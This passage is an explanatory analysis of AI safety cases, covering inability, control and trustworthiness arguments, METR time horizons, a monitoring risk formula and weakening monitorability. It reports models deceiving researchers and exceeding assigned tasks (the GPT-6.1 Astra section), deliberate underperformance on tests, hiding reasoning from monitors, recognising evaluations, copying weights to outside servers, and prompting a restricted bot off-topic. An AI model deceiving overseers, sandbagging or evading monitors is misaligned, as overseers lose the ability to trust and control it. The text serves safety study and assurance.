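Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case for advanced AI as a rationale that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during a stated period. The acceptance criterion might be a probability below 0.1%. The developer breaks this claim down into particular outcomes that must not happen. For example, nobody may use the model to develop a weapon of mass destruction, and the model may not copy its own weights to an outside server. The developer then argues that each outcome is unlikely, using four types of argument:

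- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause the outcome even if nobody restricted it.
- **Control:** the model couldn't cause the outcome because of restrictions such as monitors.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the outcome, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

To make an inability argument, a team of testers (a red team) lists plans the model or its users could follow to cause the outcome. The team then designs harmless proxy tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks in case it has an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. If the model still fails the tasks, it probably can't carry out the plans either.

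This claim is much narrower than the one for the warehouse vehicle. A model could pass and still give a patient the wrong dose, because one wrong dose doesn't count as a catastrophe.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object to considering a model's capabilities in isolation. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon does harm only if somebody has the intention and resources to use the explanation. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) scheme links arguments about the ethics of a deployment, the whole system, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any underlying general-purpose model.

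They accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They compare these to a common-cause failure, a single fault that can disable several parts of a system. They want developers to show with high confidence that the model doesn't behave that way, and to assess the remaining risk once it is clear where the model will be used.

### A ranking of arguments

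Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on three scales. Practicality is how soon a developer could make the argument. Maximum strength is how much confidence it could give at best. Scalability is how capable a model can become before the argument stops working. These are their ratings for some of the main types:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
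| Inability, shown by capability tests | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| The model isn't pretending to be safe | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model itself believes its actions are safe | Moderate | Varies | Strong |
| Truthful AI advisers say the model is safe | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

This ranks arguments instead of applications, and dominance has the same difficulty ranking them. Inability tests are at least as practical as control but scale less well, so neither clearly ranks higher. None of the sixteen arguments gets the top mark on all three scales.

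The levels are better defined than many in this field, and someone could later check whether an argument met them. For example, "strong" practicality means a leading AI company could do the remaining work within a year, without fundamental research. "Moderate" scalability means the argument still works for systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks, by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies.

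The ratings are four authors' estimates, which they didn't compare with the outcomes of real safety cases. In 2025, Habli and colleagues wrote that independent reviewers had yet to scrutinise arguments of this kind. The practicality rating for capability tests is "strong" in the heading but "moderate - strong" in the explanation, because understanding the assumptions behind the tests could take significant research. Each scale has only three levels, so the difference between moderate and strong is half the range.

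The ratings are most useful as a warning that a safety argument can stop working over time. Clymer and colleagues expect that, as models become more powerful, developers will rely first on arguments from inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference. A developer therefore needs to have the next argument ready before the current one fails.

### How an inability argument expires

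For most applications in the earlier sections, a better model makes the safety case easier, as when the warehouse team's network misses fewer people. Improving a general-purpose model can invalidate its safety case, because the abilities that make the model useful overlap with those that make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of cognitive work could also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

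METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks and now reach up to 27 hours.

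Suppose a harmful software project would take a skilled person 216 hours, eight times the current horizon. At that pace, the horizon would reach it after three doublings, or about eleven months. But the danger would start sooner, because the horizon marks a 50% success rate and an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 5% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. The safety case might therefore last only a few months. This estimate wouldn't apply to a harmful project that needs laboratory work.

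Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). If a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon is too long for those tasks to measure. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Software can't always grade open-ended work, so people sometimes have to, which is slower and less consistent.

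Measuring a model's dangerous abilities can also depend on how much of its reasoning evaluators can see, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped to show that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. An inability argument of this kind is weaker for a model that does more of its reasoning where evaluators can't see it.

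### Control when monitoring gets harder

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that restrictions will contain it. Clymer and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the risk. Assume that the developer shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and attempts continue until one of these happens, the chance that an attempt succeeds first is:

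s / (s + c)

Suppose 1% of attempts would succeed, the developer would catch 90%, and the other 9% would fail unnoticed. The result is about 1.1%. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the developer would also have to show that the model has less than a 9% chance of ever making a serious attempt. With worse monitoring, where 10% of attempts succeed and the developer catches only 50%, the result is 17%, and the chance of an attempt must be below 0.6%. A safety case with a weaker monitor therefore relies more on the model's trustworthiness.

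The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model could learn from an attempt that nobody noticed. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

The value of s has to come from testers who try to defeat the restrictions. By the 3/p rule, 300 failed attacks in a row would support a success rate below 1%, but only if those attacks are as good as the model's best. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this assumption becomes difficult to justify once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. It predicts that both inability and control arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, which will then need trustworthiness arguments.

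In 2024, Clymer and colleagues named three arguments that did best across their scales. In monitoring, other models check what a model receives and produces. In externalised reasoning, a model has to think in readable text that a monitor can check. With testbeds, auditors practise predicting the behaviour of models trained to behave in a known way.

Recent evidence is unfavourable for the first two. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. This shows that developers can't count on models thinking in readable text by default. It doesn't refute the 2024 ratings, because the argument from externalised reasoning always required developers to design models to think that way.

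AISI had predicted much of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. The May forecast is one of the few about assurance that anyone has followed up, although AISI both made it and checked it.

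### When a model suspects a test

Trustworthiness arguments use a model's observed behaviour in many situations as evidence that it will behave the same way in use. The failure-free testing rule similarly assumes that tests resemble real operation. A model that recognises tests can break that assumption.

In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. If a model with that rate passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the result would normally support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Counting only the tests in which the model did not consider this possibility leaves 120, which support a bound of only one in 40. This is the most cautious reading, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

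Rare failures are a problem even if testers have no reason to distrust the model. If they hold a million conversations with it and find no dangerous failure, they can claim a failure rate below three in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 300 failures a day. Clymer and colleagues focus on designs in which several models would have to fail together, because rare failures are so hard to rule out. The safety argument then depends on the models not failing for a shared reason, as it does for a car with three pedestrian detectors. Clymer and colleagues think developers can easily check by experiment whether different training data makes the models' mistakes less related. Such experiments might work for ordinary mistakes, but they are much less reassuring if the models could coordinate.

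Developers can't yet rely on deference, which requires AI advisers whose judgement about safety is at least as reliable as that of the people who now decide. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is similar to the work a safety adviser would have to do, so for now developers have to rely on control and on incomplete evidence of trustworthiness.

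### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

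The case is a rare public example of a model that failed on safety grounds before release. The usual criteria could have done little to predict the failure. OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. All three are general-purpose models from the same developer, so they would have received almost the same scores for task, environment and type of system. The outcome seems to have depended on how the particular model turned out after training.

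According to Gangwar, GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. This forecast about ability gives no reason to expect that the model will stay within its instructions, and a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to depart from them. It isn't clear from the news reports whether anyone at OpenAI had doubts before or during training, so the shortfall may have been less of a surprise inside the company.

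OpenAI's tests kept the model from reaching the public, but the company had to pay for the training before getting the results.

### A safety case before training?

Safety is another reason, besides cost, to want an earlier answer. An untested warehouse network is harmless while it stays on a server, but a general-purpose model with catastrophic abilities could be dangerous before its release, because somebody could steal it or the developer could use it for internal research. Clymer and colleagues count such internal use as a deployment that needs a safety case.

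A regulator could go further and require a safety case before training starts, but detailed proposals are hard to find. Clymer and colleagues say only that people could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Habli and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, in its safety framework, considers safety cases during development as well as before and after deployment.

One objection is that nobody can forecast a new model's abilities well enough. The forum post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that people can't predict the benchmark scores of future models, because benchmarks hard enough for those models don't exist yet. METR's time horizons partly solve this by putting old and new models on one scale. But the next model can still depart from a trend across many models, and scaling laws are often unreliable for particular tasks.

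A forecast doesn't have to be exact if the margin is wide. If predictions of a time horizon are sometimes wrong by a factor of four, the predicted horizon should be well below a quarter of the dangerous level. This is easy to show when developers plan to train a smaller model than one they have already tested, using similar methods. It is hardest to show for a model meant to be the most capable yet, for which a regulator would most want a safety case.

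Evidence that a model is trustworthy can't exist before the model is trained, because testers have no behaviour to observe. Control is more promising, because a developer can secure its servers, build the monitors and test them on an older model before training the new one, although the older model may be easier to catch misbehaving.

Before training, a developer could therefore honestly submit only a conditional plan, much like a preliminary safety case for a reactor. It would state the security measures, when testers will examine the model during training, and which results would stop the work. The tests would have to be frequent enough that the model couldn't cross the whole safety margin between two of them.

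The argument for letting a regulator refuse permission based on a forecast is stronger for general-purpose AI models than for a screening device, because building the model could itself endanger people. How much stronger depends on the likelihood of theft or misuse inside the company, which better security can reduce.

### Narrow products built on general models

Many companies build single-purpose products on a supplier's general-purpose model. Such a product has a task, users, a setting and a safety target, so most of the ordinary criteria apply again. The BIG argument allows for such products by letting the safety argument for a specific purpose draw on a separate argument about the underlying general-purpose model.

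Habli and colleagues describe how a model's specific purpose helped a team identify, measure and reduce a hazard. The model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose can be dangerous. The model recommended them in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The team then changed the training to penalise such jumps, and the rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

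A company that buys access to a general model usually can't change its training in this way. It can still put a conventional guard around the model, such as one that blocks any dose change above a limit.

Updates are a bigger problem for a developer who uses a supplier's model than for one who trains their own, because the supplier decides when to make them. Failure-free testing can take months, but OpenAI planned to launch the successor to GPT-6 Astra only a month after launching Astra. The product's developer should therefore find out before starting whether the supplier will keep one version available long enough.

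Sharing a supplier can also undermine redundancy. If a hospital uses one product to suggest a treatment and another to check it, and both run on the same general model, they may make the same mistake. The hospital might not know that the two products share a model.

The risk that a model detects it is being tested should matter less for a narrow product, because a team can replay real scans or prescription requests, which look the same as the inputs the model will receive in use. Realistic testing is much harder for an agent that works on a company's computers for days, because testers have to imitate a whole workplace.

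How far the ordinary criteria apply depends on what restricts the product's use. If a company relies on an instruction telling a general-purpose model to discuss only customers' bills, the operating domain stays narrow only while the model follows that instruction, and a customer may be able to prompt it to give medical advice. If customers instead choose from a menu and the software accepts only ten possible answers from the model, the team can examine the worst consequence of each answer before buying access to any model.
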